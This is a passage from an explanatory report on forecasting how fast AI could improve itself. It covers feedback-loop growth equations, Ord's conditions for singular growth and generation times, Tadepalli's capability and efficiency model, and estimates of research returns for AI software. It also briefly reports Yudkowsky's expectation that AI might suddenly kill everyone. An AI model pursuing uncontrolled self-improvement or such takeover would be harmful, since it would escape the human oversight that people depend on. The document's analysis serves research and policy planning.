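Christiano proposed in reply to measure something closer to the ability in question. He offered to forecast benchmark scores, revenue or the computing power needed for a fixed task, and asked Yudkowsky to name quantities they disagreed about. Yudkowsky agreed that the fall in computing power needed for a task would be interesting to measure, but doubted that it was relevant to anything important. Christiano's approach works better for an ability that people already measure, such as solving competition problems. No past cases show what score corresponds to the point at which AI can improve itself without human help.

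World output is also a weak warning sign because it can lag behind AI capability. Yudkowsky expected output to grow by about 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone, because regulation and slow adoption would keep earlier systems from transforming the economy. The lag could occur even if he is wrong that AI will kill everyone.

### How far history narrows the forecast

The historical record shows that growth need not stay near its present rate. Output took centuries to double under farming and now doubles in less than twenty years, and even large errors in the ancient data wouldn't change that conclusion. The record also makes a doubling time of weeks or months worth considering, but two economic transitions are too few to rule out a much smaller speed-up, or none.

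Extrapolation also doesn't set a useful limit on how soon an acceleration could begin. Hanson's dates range from 1976 to well into the next century, depending on what he assumes will stay the same, and Roodman's median date shifts by almost two decades depending on which data he uses. Neither used information about AI.

For a government planning its inspectorate, how gradually growth accelerates matters as much as when. Under Christiano's rule, the government would have years of unusually fast growth in which to react. In Hanson's illustration, growth of 5.3% instead of 5% in 2041 would look like an ordinary good year. The first unmistakable sign would be 10% growth in 2042, a year before the economy more than doubled.

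## Choosing an equation for the feedback loop

A forecaster who wants to calculate how fast AI would improve itself, rather than extend past economic growth, needs an equation that relates the quality of today's AI systems to the pace of research on the next ones. The choice of equation matters because two equations can fit the same measurements even though one implies that growth will keep speeding up and the other implies that it will stop.

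### The standard model

Most recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how researchers produce new ideas:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of technology and dA/dt is how fast it rises. L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. In Ord's explanation, the other two terms describe obstacles to progress. The exponent λ is at most 1, and is lower the more researchers get in each other's way, such as by duplicating work. At a λ of 0.7, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.6 times as fast. The exponent β is above zero and measures how much harder ideas get to find once the easy ones have been found.

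With a fixed number of researchers, this equation gives slower than exponential growth. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δ × L^λ × A^(−β), which falls as A rises. Jones suggested that technology had kept growing because it allowed the population to grow, which supplied more researchers.

AI is another way to get more researchers. Let A now stand for software quality, in the sense of how much work an AI system does with a given amount of computing power. Let C be the computing power that a company uses to run AI researchers. The amount of AI labour is then

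L = C × A

because a company whose AI researchers need half as much computing power can run twice as many of them. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1 − β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

If the computing power stays fixed, everything in front of the last term is a constant, k, and the model becomes

dA/dt = kA^p, where p = 1 + λ − β

Doubling A now has two effects on the growth rate. It doubles the AI labour, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and it makes further ideas harder to find, which multiplies it by 2^(−β). If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, the two effects are 1.62 and 0.71, so the growth rate rises by about 15% with every doubling. Growth accelerates whenever λ is larger than β. One can also express this condition as a growth exponent p above 1, or as a ratio r = λ ÷ β above 1. (Ord's paper uses the letter r for p.)

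This equation has the same form as Kremer's for population, with p in place of 1 + B, so each doubling takes 2^(1 − p) times as long as the one before. The table starts from an assumed first doubling time of 4.5 months, as Chan and colleagues do.

| p | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time to grow about 1,000-fold | Time to reach infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | twice as long | 384 years | never |
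| 0.5 | 41% longer | 28 years | never |
| 0.9 | 7% longer | 5.2 years | never |
| 1 | equally long | 3.8 years | never |
| 1.1 | 7% shorter | 2.8 years | 5.6 years |
| 1.4 | 24% shorter | 17 months | 19 months |
| 2 | half as long | 9 months | 9 months |

Growth is linear when p is 0, quadratic when p is 0.5 and exponential when p is 1. Growth is singular when p is above 1, meaning A reaches infinity at a finite date. Chan and colleagues' estimate of 76% corresponds to a p of about 1.4.

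The times to the first thousandfold improvement in the rows for 0.9 and 1.1 differ by less than a factor of two, although only p = 1.1 leads to infinity in finite time. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) showed that the date of infinity moves later as p falls towards 1 but stays finite for any p above 1. In suitable units, infinity arrives at time 1 when p is 2, at time 10 when p is 1.1 and at time 100 when p is 1.01.

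The derivation leaves out human researchers, so it applies only once AI does the research. It also treats progress as a growing number of copies of the same kind of worker. Ord considers it something of a lower bound because a company could also use its AI researchers to make the next system more intelligent.

### Solomonoff's computers

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, based a feedback loop on the price of computing. The amount of computing a dollar bought was doubling about every four years, and Solomonoff assumed that the rate of improvement was proportional to the number of computer scientists, human and artificial. Once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the doubling time would fall to two years, and it would keep falling as a company or country bought more artificial ones.

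He found that the amount spent on AI affected the timing less than one might expect. If a year's spending could buy the equivalent of the entire human computer science community at the starting prices, computing power would go to infinity in about 4.5 years. With a tenth of that spending it would take about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21.5. He thought the middle case realistic and expected prices to be low enough for it to begin around 2025, so computing power would go to infinity in about 2036.

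Ord retells the argument in a simpler form. AI does all the work of improving computers, so each time computers become twice as fast, the AI researchers also think twice as fast and the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Yudkowsky made the same calculation on a mailing list in November 1996 and wrote that "all you need is recursive Moore's Law". Hanson had suggested that getting smarter might become difficult so quickly that even smarter beings would take longer to make each further improvement. Hanson (1996) responded to the calculation by saying that computer power is not the same as smartness and that the doublings needed a more detailed argument.

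The standard model supports this request. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, p is 2. Since λ can't exceed 1, p can only be 2 if λ is 1 and β is 0. The calculation therefore works only if researchers never duplicate each other's work and ideas never get harder to find. Hanson's suggestion corresponds to a p below 1.

The series also has no lower limit on how long a doubling takes. Suppose no doubling can take less than a month. The first five still take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and make computers 32 times faster after 46.5 months. The sixth, which would have taken about three weeks, now takes a month, as does every later one. At the end of the fourth year, when computer speed becomes infinite in the original series, computers are about 90 times their starting speed. After that they get about 4,000 times faster every year. This is still extremely fast, but it is ordinary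 exponential growth, so their speed never becomes infinite.

### Between exponential and singular growth

A power of A is a convenient choice, but nothing guarantees that real returns follow one. Ord therefore studies the general equation

dA/dt = f(A)

where f can be any function that gives the speed of progress at each level of A. Growth is super-exponential, with doubling times that keep shrinking towards zero, if f(A) ÷ A rises without limit. Singular growth requires more. At level A, a small gain dA takes a time of dA ÷ f(A). Adding up these times for the whole climb gives

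time to reach infinity = ∫ dA ÷ f(A), from the starting level to infinity

Growth is singular if this total is finite and f(A) stays above zero as A rises, since growth stops at any level where f(A) is zero.

If f is a power of A, every case of super-exponential growth is also singular. This is not true in general. Ord's example is

dA/dt = A × log A

Starting from A = 2, the first doubling takes roughly one unit of time, the second roughly half a unit, the third a third, and so on. The doubling times shrink towards zero, but the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit, so A never reaches infinity in finite time. It grows as a double exponential, meaning that the number of digits in A grows exponentially.

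Moravec had come across nearly the same function and found that squaring the logarithm makes A reach infinity in finite time again. Multiplying A × log A by log(log A) instead produces triple exponential growth, which stays finite. Ord shows that one can keep multiplying by such factors indefinitely and always stay just below the threshold for reaching infinity in finite time.

A law like A × log A could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity rises slightly as the community grows, in proportion to log A. Sandberg (2009) reports a similar argument about networks in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. The inventor Ray Kurzweil thought that the internet's value to each user grows with the logarithm of the number of users, so its total value for n users is n × log n. Ord still regards this as a narrow zone, because a little duplicated work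 or a slight increase in the difficulty of finding ideas would push growth out of it.

The threshold for a singularity matters less to a forecaster than it seems. With the same constant in front, A × log A is larger than A^1.1 from about A = 3 until A passes three quadrillion. Growing from 10 to a quadrillion takes 2.7 units of time under the first law and 7.6 under the second, although only the second reaches infinity in a finite time. Anyone preparing for a thousandfold or millionfold improvement would therefore have less time under the first law.

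### Generation time

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, as if each small gain immediately helped to produce the next. Real feedback takes time. When a microphone is 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the howl gets louder about every tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to reach the microphone. A continuous equation describes this well enough, but in AI research a single round of feedback can last for months.

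Ord writes A_n for the level of AI after n rounds, so that

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, the continuous equation reaches infinity at time 1. If each round instead takes one unit of time, A is only 2 at time 1, and then rises to 6, 42, 1,806 and more than three million over the next four rounds. Each of these values is finite, and only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date. So no function f can produce singular growth if rounds have a constant length, or if they get shorter but never fall below some minimum length. Ord reaches the same result with a continuous equation in which today's progress depends on the level of AI a fixed time ago.

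Singular growth remains possible if the rounds keep getting shorter without limit. The length of a round, here the time from one AI system to its improved successor, is the generation time, T, which Fermi also needed for his pile. Ord proves that A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

- the generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time;
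- the gains in A from all the rounds add up to infinity.

He calls the first the Zeno condition, after the philosopher whose runner must cover infinitely many ever shorter distances. If only finitely many rounds occur before any given date, A stays finite because each round adds a finite amount. If infinitely many rounds occur but their gains have a finite total, A stays bounded. If both conditions hold, A passes every finite level before the date reached by adding up all the generation times.

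Strongly meeting one condition can't make up for failing the other. Ord compares two loops. In one, round n takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. In the other, round n takes 1/n^1.01 units and adds just 1/n to A. Only the second loop is singular, because only its rounds take a finite total time. Yet if both start at A = 1, then after four rounds, or about two units of time, the first loop has reached a number with 620 digits and the second has reached 3.1. The theorem describes growth in the limit, and a singular loop can still be the slower one over the next few years.

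The theorem is more useful as a warning about doubling times. Suppose a company finishes one round every month, and its AI gets 2 times better in the first month, 4 times in the second, 16 times in the third and 256 times in the fourth. Each month contains twice as many doublings as the one before, so the doubling time falls from a month to half a month, then a quarter and an eighth. A is finite at the end of every month. But the doubling times shrink in the same proportions as Solomonoff's series, and a forecaster who counted each one only once might expect A to become infinite after two months. Ord therefore wants companies to measure their generation times separately, and suggests that regulators could require them to report these times, especially for training runs.

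### The phases of an explosion

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. The loops that could improve AI have very different lengths. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades, and designing a better way to train a model takes months. An AI agent needs only seconds to rewrite the software that connects it to its tools, but that software is a small part of what makes the agent good at research, so the gains would soon run out if nothing else changed. Self-improvement might shorten each loop a great deal, but Ord expects each to include a step that can't be shortened below some minimum time.

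If generation time has a minimum, he finds it plausible that an intelligence explosion would go through several phases. Before it begins, humans do the research and AI improves exponentially. As AI takes over more of the work, generations get shorter and growth is super-exponential. Once generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Eventually AI approaches some limit and growth levels off.

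For example, suppose every round makes AI 50% better. If a round takes human researchers a year, the doubling time is about 20 months. If automation gradually shortens each round to a month, the doubling time falls to 1.7 months and stays there until AI nears the ceiling. Someone who measured progress while the rounds were getting shorter would see each doubling take less time than the last. The standard model would fit these data well and give a date when AI capability becomes infinite, but the rounds would stop getting shorter before that date.

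This picture depends on each round improving AI by a constant percentage. If each round instead adds a constant amount, growth is linear once the rounds reach their minimum length. Ord also stresses that progress could be dangerously fast without any of these changes in the shape of growth. If AI simply made research ten times as fast, companies would make as much progress each year as human researchers make in a decade.

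### Why measurements can't settle whether growth will explode

Whether growth is singular depends on f(A) at every level up to infinity, but measurements cover only a finite range. Ord concludes that measuring returns over a limited period cannot confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the rest of the curve.

Two laws for the speed of progress, A^1.1 and A^1.1 × (1 − A/1000), agree to within 1% up to A = 10. The table shows how long software would take to reach each level of A under each law, if it starts at A = 1 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

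| Level of A | A^1.1 | A^1.1 × (1 − A/1000) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.8 months | 13.9 months |
| 100 | 24.8 months | 25.3 months |
| 500 | 31.1 months | 33.8 months |
| 999 | 33.5 months | 57.4 months |
| Infinity | 67 months | never |

At A = 10, the two forecasts are less than two days apart, and no laboratory measures software quality nearly well enough to detect that difference. Under the second law, growth stops accelerating at about A = 91, roughly two years after the start, and A never exceeds 1,000. A forecaster with data only up to A = 10 would have no reason to prefer either law, except that the first is simpler.

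Data can also hide a singularity. If A grows at a speed of A^0.9, its percentage growth rate keeps falling. Adding a term of A² ÷ 1,000,000 changes the speed by less than 1% until A is above 4,000, but it makes A reach infinity in a finite time. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, noticed a similar problem with one of his own curves, which goes to infinity but could be mistaken for an exponential partway there.

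Even a clear acceleration isn't enough to identify the equation. Suppose some measure of AI grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after that. This could be the beginning of the singular growth in the economic models, but the growth rate could also keep rising by the same amount every month. With continuous compounding, the measure would then follow the curve e^(0.05t²), where t is the time in months. It would be about 1,340 times as high after a year, but still finite at every date. In the standard model, the growth rate rises by a fixed percentage with every doubling of A, and three months of noisy data aren't enough to distinguish that from a fixed monthly rise.

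Ord still considers such measurements useful. If progress more than doubles whenever A doubles, he counts this as evidence for an explosion, and if it less than doubles, as evidence against. He also recommends watching whether this ratio is rising or falling, and how much further generation times could fall. Under the table's second law, for instance, the ratio starts to decline well before growth stops. But all these loops are very sensitive near the threshold, and if p turns out to be close to 1, no realistic measurement will show whether it is above or below 1.

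A forecaster can predict future progress from past progress only by adding an assumption, as in Wolpert's argument about search methods. Here, that assumption is the equation. If the forecaster fits p to data on AI research, they also assume that p will stay the same at levels of software quality that nobody has reached.

### What A stands for

An equation for A is useful only once someone has decided what A measures. Ord illustrates this with Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess programs. A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one. If a program gains 100 points every year, its rating grows linearly, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by 78% a year. Both descriptions are correct because the rating is a logarithmic measure of the playing strength used to calculate the odds.

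Doubling times may therefore shrink on one scale but not on another, even when the two scales measure the same AI progress in different units. The measure that grew by 10%, 20% and 30% a month has shrinking doubling times. Its logarithm grows only with the square of time, so each doubling of the logarithm takes 41% longer than the last.

The date at which a quantity reaches infinity depends less on how it is measured. If a quantity goes to infinity on a certain day, so does its logarithm. Ord shows that this holds for any two measures where one can't grow without limit unless the other does too. It fails when one of the measures has a maximum. METR's time horizon, for example, could go to infinity just because reliability had reached 100%.

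Software efficiency might be another such measure. An AI system with unlimited efficiency could solve any problem that enough computation can solve. But much of the recent progress in AI comes from training on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and Ord points out that more efficiency might not help with tasks that nobody has a clear way to score. Efficiency could then go to infinity while the AI remained worse than people at part of their work.

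In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) gives a mathematical critique of the standard model, in which enough copies of a weak researcher can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli points out that the model implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

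Tadepalli's model therefore divides AI research into many tasks and tracks two quantities. Capability is the share of the tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much an AI system gets done per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do. If an AI system starts writing better code with the same computing power, this counts as a gain in efficiency rather than capability, because AI was already doing the coding. Even superhuman skill at choosing research directions would count as efficiency.

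An explosion with fixed computing power and a fixed number of human researchers requires two inequalities to hold:

- efficiency: λη > β
- capability: λμ > (1 − σ)β

When A rises by 1%, output per unit of computing power rises by η% and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks by μ%. The number σ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily more work on one task can replace work on another. The lower σ is, the more an unfinished task holds up the rest.

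Suppose a company has 100 human researchers, AI can do 90% of the tasks, and σ is 0.5. By Tadepalli's formula, no amount of computing power or efficiency could make the company more productive than 10,000 researchers, because 100 people still have to do the remaining 10%. But if the AI systems can supply only as much labour as another 100 researchers, the company can never do more work than 200 researchers, however capable the AI becomes, because greater capability only spreads the same AI labour over more tasks.

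In the long run, the weaker of the two determines the growth exponent. The standard model is the special case in which AI can do every task and A is efficiency itself. Tadepalli ran simulations with inputs drawn from the published estimates. Efficiency improved fast enough in 56% of the draws and capability in 85%, but both did in only 49%. Tadepalli says 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the inputs came from ranges chosen to cover the evidence. But since both improved fast enough less often than either one did, a forecaster who tracks only one will overestimate the chance of an explosion.

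The model contains no generation time, and both quantities follow fixed power laws, so any lasting acceleration in it necessarily leads to a singularity. Ord's objections to the standard model therefore apply to this one as well. The model also never reaches full automation, because humans always keep a shrinking share of tasks, and it leaves out the computing power that experiments need.

### When a wrong equation is good enough

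Some economists have rejected singular equations on principle. Sandberg describes a paper that set two requirements for a plausible model of knowledge. Knowledge must not become infinite at a finite future date, and it must not have been zero at a finite past date. In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, a p above 1 breaks the first requirement and a p below 1 breaks the second, so p must equal 1, which makes growth exponential.

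Sandberg objects that a highly simplified model doesn't have to hold for all time. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity also produce infinities, and physicists take these as signs of where the theories stop applying. He thinks a growth model should be judged by how well it fits the past and present, not by what it predicts for a date when it would no longer apply. Solomonoff likewise wrote of his own equations that an infinity usually means they are breaking down, but he still thought it very likely that the community of computer scientists, human and artificial, would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

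This defence is sound but incomplete. Neither it nor the equation shows where the useful range ends, except that it must end before the infinity. Von Foerster's population curve, for example, failed decades before its final date. Sandberg notes that almost any equation with slightly increasing returns produces singular growth, so finding such growth in many models is weak evidence about the world. He also warns that people who believe in a singularity are more likely to look for models that contain one.

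A forecaster can at least check how much the choice of equation matters for a given question. At the 76% that Chan and colleagues estimate, software gets a thousand times better in 17.5 months and a million times better in just under 19. If no doubling can take less than a month, the thousandfold improvement takes 19 months and the millionfold one takes 29. A government that needs two years to set up an inspectorate would be too late for the thousandfold improvement under either equation. The choice matters if its plans depend on whether the millionfold improvement will also have happened by then, because that is true only under the first equation.

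## Estimating how fast doubling times will shrink

In the standard model, how fast doubling times shrink depends only on λ − β, where λ is how strongly progress responds to more research labour and β is how fast new ideas get harder to find. Researchers can't measure either number directly, so they infer both by comparing how fast a technology improved in the past with how fast the research effort behind it grew.

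### Dividing one growth rate by another

In the standard model, technology grows at a rate of δ × L^λ × A^(−β), where L is research labour and A is the level of technology. Suppose this rate stays constant for decades while L and A both grow exponentially. The rise in L^λ must then exactly offset the rise in A^β, so λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of A. Rearranging gives the returns to research effort:

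r = λ ÷ β = growth rate of technology ÷ growth rate of research labour

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call this the naive method and apply it to the US economy. Between 1948 and 2014, productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%, so r was about 0.27. The data come from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who got a similar value, 0.32, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They also found that computer chips, farming and drug development needed more and more research labour to keep improving at the same rate. Progress accelerates only if r is above 1, so a feedback loop with an r this low would slow down.

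Estimating λ and β separately is much harder, because it requires periods when research labour and technology did not rise together. In the American data they rose almost together. Erdil and colleagues calculate that, for this purpose, the 67 yearly figures are worth only about three independent ones. Their best fit has a λ of 1.33 and a β of 5.42, with standard errors of about 0.8 and 2.5. They could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that research effort, as Bloom's team measured it, had no effect on productivity. If λ is above zero, their estimate of the ratio r is more precise, at about 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06.

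The ratio r indicates whether progress will accelerate, but the rate of acceleration depends on the difference λ − β, and data like these provide little information about that difference.

### Three estimates for AI research

The estimates that Chan and colleagues use come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They studied computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. To measure progress, they used published estimates of how quickly software had improved in each subfield. For research labour, they counted the papers published each year. (Chan and colleagues describe this as a count of authors.)

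The data for each subfield included only one average rate of improvement, not a yearly record. The estimates therefore come from a Bayesian method, which starts with a wide range of possible values for λ and β and gives more weight to those that fit the data. With so little data, the results depend partly on the starting range.

For computer vision, the central estimate of r is 1.26, with a 90% interval of 0.73 to 2.09. For language models it is 1.89, with an interval of 1.07 to 3.21. Reinforcement learning has the widest interval, 0.38 to 2.71, and its central estimate lies between 1.2 and 1.9. All three central estimates are above 1, which implies progress would accelerate under full automation, but only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1.

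Ho and Whitfill point out that chess has much better data, because ratings measure how strong a program was at each date. Erdil and colleagues studied the chess program Stockfish and treated roughly every 100 rating points as a doubling of efficiency. Tadepalli lists their central estimate of r for chess, the subfield with the best record of progress, as 0.83, which is below 1. The 95% interval runs from 0.53 to 1.12.

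### The seventeen-month calculation

Chan and colleagues average the central estimates for the three subfields and get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. The next doubling then takes 1 ÷ 1.31, or 76%, as long. Progress becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine and add up the times, starting with 4.5 months:

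4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

The rounding is not necessary. When progress is ten times as fast, the doubling time has shrunk to a tenth of its starting value, and the sum simplifies to

months until progress is ten times as fast = 0.9 × 4.5 ÷ (1 − 2^−(λ − β))

This makes it easy to try other values. The table holds β at 1, so that λ − β equals r − 1.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Improvement in software before progress is ten times as fast | Time this takes |
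|---|---|---|---|
| 3.21 | 78% shorter | 2.8-fold | 5 months |
| 1.89 | 46% shorter | 13-fold | 9 months |
| 1.39 | 24% shorter | 370-fold | 17 months |
| 1.26 | 16% shorter | 7,000-fold | 2 years |
| 1.07 | 5% shorter | 190 trillion-fold | 7 years |
| 0.73 | 21% longer | – | never |

The values 3.21 and 1.07 are the two ends of the interval for language models, so a single dataset is compatible with anything from five months to seven years. Even seven years may be too short, because software would first have to become 190 trillion times better, and nobody knows whether that much improvement is possible.

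If a government needs two years to set up its inspectorate and wants it ready before progress is ten times as fast, it has enough time only if r is below about 1.27. The central estimate of r for computer vision is almost exactly at that limit, and the one for language models is far above it.

The result is also proportional to the length of the first doubling. If that takes nine months instead of 4.5, every time in the table doubles.

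### A λ above 1

A λ of 1.40 means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, but in the standard model λ can't exceed 1. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that exponents above 1 are unrealistic. They say the data are too limited to estimate λ and β separately, but they hope the ratio of the two is still about right.

But the 17 months depend on the difference between λ and β, not their ratio, r. If r stays at 1.39 and λ is 1, β is 0.72, and progress takes 23 months to become ten times as fast. With a λ of 0.7 it takes 32 months, and with a λ of 0.5 it takes 44. So a forecaster who knew r exactly could still be wrong about the time by a factor of two or more.

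A high λ causes another problem, because it implies a very large jump in the speed of progress at full automation. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs, a single developer could run the equivalent of at least two million top researchers. Leading companies now employ thousands. Under the equation, a sudden thousandfold increase in research labour would make progress about 16,000 times faster if λ is 1.4, and about 126 times faster if it is 0.7.

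Chan and colleagues leave this jump out by starting the calculation at today's pace. This makes their forecast cautious in one respect, since a much larger workforce would presumably speed up research at least somewhat on the first day. It also means they don't apply the equation where it gives its most extreme answers. Ho and Whitfill note that the equation has no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress instantly. Economists developed the equation for economies where research labour and productivity grow by a few per cent a year.

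### Counting the researchers

To calculate r, a forecaster has to decide whose research to count. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of artificial light among their cases but gave up because they could not construct a single measure of the relevant research, which included work on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs.

AI research has the same difficulty. Language models use residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network and owe much to work on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill count only papers on deep learning and natural language processing for language models, so they leave such contributions out. Adding all the vision papers would include a great deal of work that never helped language models.

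How much this matters depends on how quickly the omitted group grew. If 1,000 people work on a problem inside a field and 1,000 contribute from outside, leaving out the second group doesn't change the estimate as long as both groups grow at the same rate, but they often don't. The staff of the leading AI companies has grown about 2.3-fold a year since late 2022, according to the figures Tadepalli uses, whereas research and engineering staff across the sector has grown by about 23% a year. Tadepalli divides efficiency growth by the first rate and gets an r of 1.07. Dividing by the second would give more than 4.

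It isn't obvious whether to count only researchers at the leading companies or to include people outside them. Researchers at these companies use published ideas from outside, which is a reason to count more people. But an idea that works on a small model at a university may fail on a very large one, so outside work may contribute less than its volume suggests.

Computing power also grew during the same years, and researchers use it for experiments. Ho and Whitfill made a second estimate that includes it, based on OpenAI between 2022 and 2025. In continuously compounded terms, software efficiency grew at a rate of 1.1 a year, staff at 0.85 and spending on computing power at 1.3. Staff growth alone would give an r of 1.1 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.3. Ho and Whitfill instead give computing power two thirds of the weight, roughly its share of the research budget:

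r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

Adding one more input to the calculation thus moves r from above 1 to below it. (How far extra AI labour can make up for a shortage of computing power is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

### Measuring the progress

Software quality is just as hard to measure. Researchers usually measure it by how much less computing power developers need each year to train a model to a fixed level of ability. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post from the research group Epoch AI, collects estimates of this reduction that range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, including error margins.

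Some of these estimates are made by comparing the computing power used to train models of similar ability. This method can give very inaccurate results when there are few models to compare. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly, and used about a fifth of the computing power. If that rate continued for a year, the computing power needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of more than 240 million. Other researchers fit a statistical model to many systems at once, but they usually assume that all companies have equally good software at any given time.

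The post's guess is that training efficiency improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. This means efficiency doubles every 3.6 months, with an interval from about two months to a year. With Chan and colleagues' values of λ and β, progress would take almost four years to become ten times as fast if the first doubling took a year, and about eight months if it took two months.

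An error in the measured rate of software progress usually affects the forecast twice, because that rate determines both the first doubling time and r. If software has improved at only half the measured rate, the first doubling takes nine months instead of 4.5, and r falls from 1.39 to about 0.7, so progress never accelerates.

The 17-month calculation may contain an error in the opposite direction. It starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, or a sixfold improvement each year. But the estimate of r for language models assumes that software improved only threefold a year, which Epoch AI considers too slow. If the sixfold rate also held during the years covered by Ho and Whitfill's data, the naive method would raise r from 1.89 to about 3.2. If progress sped up only recently, because companies put more effort into it, r need not change.

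### Training, running and what comes after

The standard model concerns how efficiently trained AI systems use computing power, which determines how many AI researchers a company can run. However, all the estimates of r that Chan and colleagues use rely on training efficiency. If a system of the same quality needs half as much computing power to train, the company can train a better system on its existing computers, but nobody knows how many extra researchers that improvement is equivalent to. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, an assumption they call "potentially questionable".

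Tadepalli therefore gives half the weight to an estimate of efficiency in use and divides the rest equally among three estimates of training efficiency. The efficiency-in-use estimate is based on the falling price of a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. It shows a 3.2-fold improvement a year, but the 90% interval runs from 1.5 to 6.8, and the data cover only open models over about a year and a half.

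The result depends heavily on which of the four estimates is used. The price data alone would give an r of about 1.4, and the lowest estimate alone, which counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale, would give about 0.1. Tadepalli's weighted average gives 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all the other inputs combined.

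Most estimates also leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as teaching a model to reason step by step or giving it better tools. These gains can be large: according to one estimate in Epoch AI's survey, the early reasoning models gained as much on some tests as they would have from ten times more training. Including such gains would raise the measured rate of progress and probably r, but r would rise by less if the forecaster also counted the many researchers who now work on these improvements.

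### Gains that appear only at large scale

The estimates so far treat software progress as the product of researchers' ideas. Some of it may instead come from training larger models, which would be a serious problem for a forecast in which computing power stays fixed.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by retraining small language models with and without the main inventions of the past decade. An earlier study estimated that software became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In the small models, all the inventions they tested together gave less than a tenfold gain, and adding published estimates for those they did not test brought the total to less than a hundredfold. The inventions' effects also overlapped, so multiplying their separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, while combining the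 inventions gave only 7.9-fold.

The switch from an older design called the LSTM to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, stood out because its advantage grew with scale. Developers began making this switch around 2017. In these experiments, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing power as a Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extending the two curves to the computing power that a typical notable model used in 2023 gives a factor of 352. At that scale, a later change in how developers divide computing power between larger models and more training text contributes another factor of 3.7, and all other changes together contribute a factor of 2.6.

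Together these factors give a 3,360-fold improvement, and the first two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues describe a company that trains the same modern design every year with more computing power and invents nothing. Its software appears to improve by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer.

If r partly reflects growth of this kind, it is too high for an explosion with fixed computing power, because the numerator includes gains that would stop when computing power stopped growing. Tom Davidson, a co-author of the paper by Chan and colleagues, gives a related reason to lower r. Each time hardware grew, researchers could look for methods that work only at the new scale, and the easiest of these had not yet been found. He compares two estimates of how long efficiency in image recognition took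 to double. One allows for this effect by holding ability fixed and gives 16 months, while the other gives nine. By the naive method, replacing nine months with 16 would lower an r of 1.26 to about 0.7.

However, fixed computing power would not rule out large gains. A company that already owned an enormous data centre when it discovered a design as important as the Transformer would get the full benefit at once, without first having to add computing power. But such a design may be hard to find. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and check. A design that looks mediocre in a small experiment may never be tested in a large one.

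The evidence for the size of the effect is thin. A typical notable model of 2023 used more than 100,000 times as much computing power as any LSTM that Gundlach and colleagues trained, so the factor of 352 is extrapolated far beyond their experiments. They also say that better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap, and they did not test improvements in training data. Epoch AI notes that models have recently improved a lot without much growth in the size of training runs, which suggests that better data matter too. If AI systems can produce better data without larger training runs, r at fixed computing power could be higher than these experiments suggest. Larger experiments would help, but few organisations have enough computing power to run them.

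The results also make r look less like a steady property of AI research. If two changes produced most of the gains over eleven years, the average rate of progress is a poor guide to when the next such change will come. Yudkowsky expected insights to produce this kind of unevenness.

### Will r stay the same?

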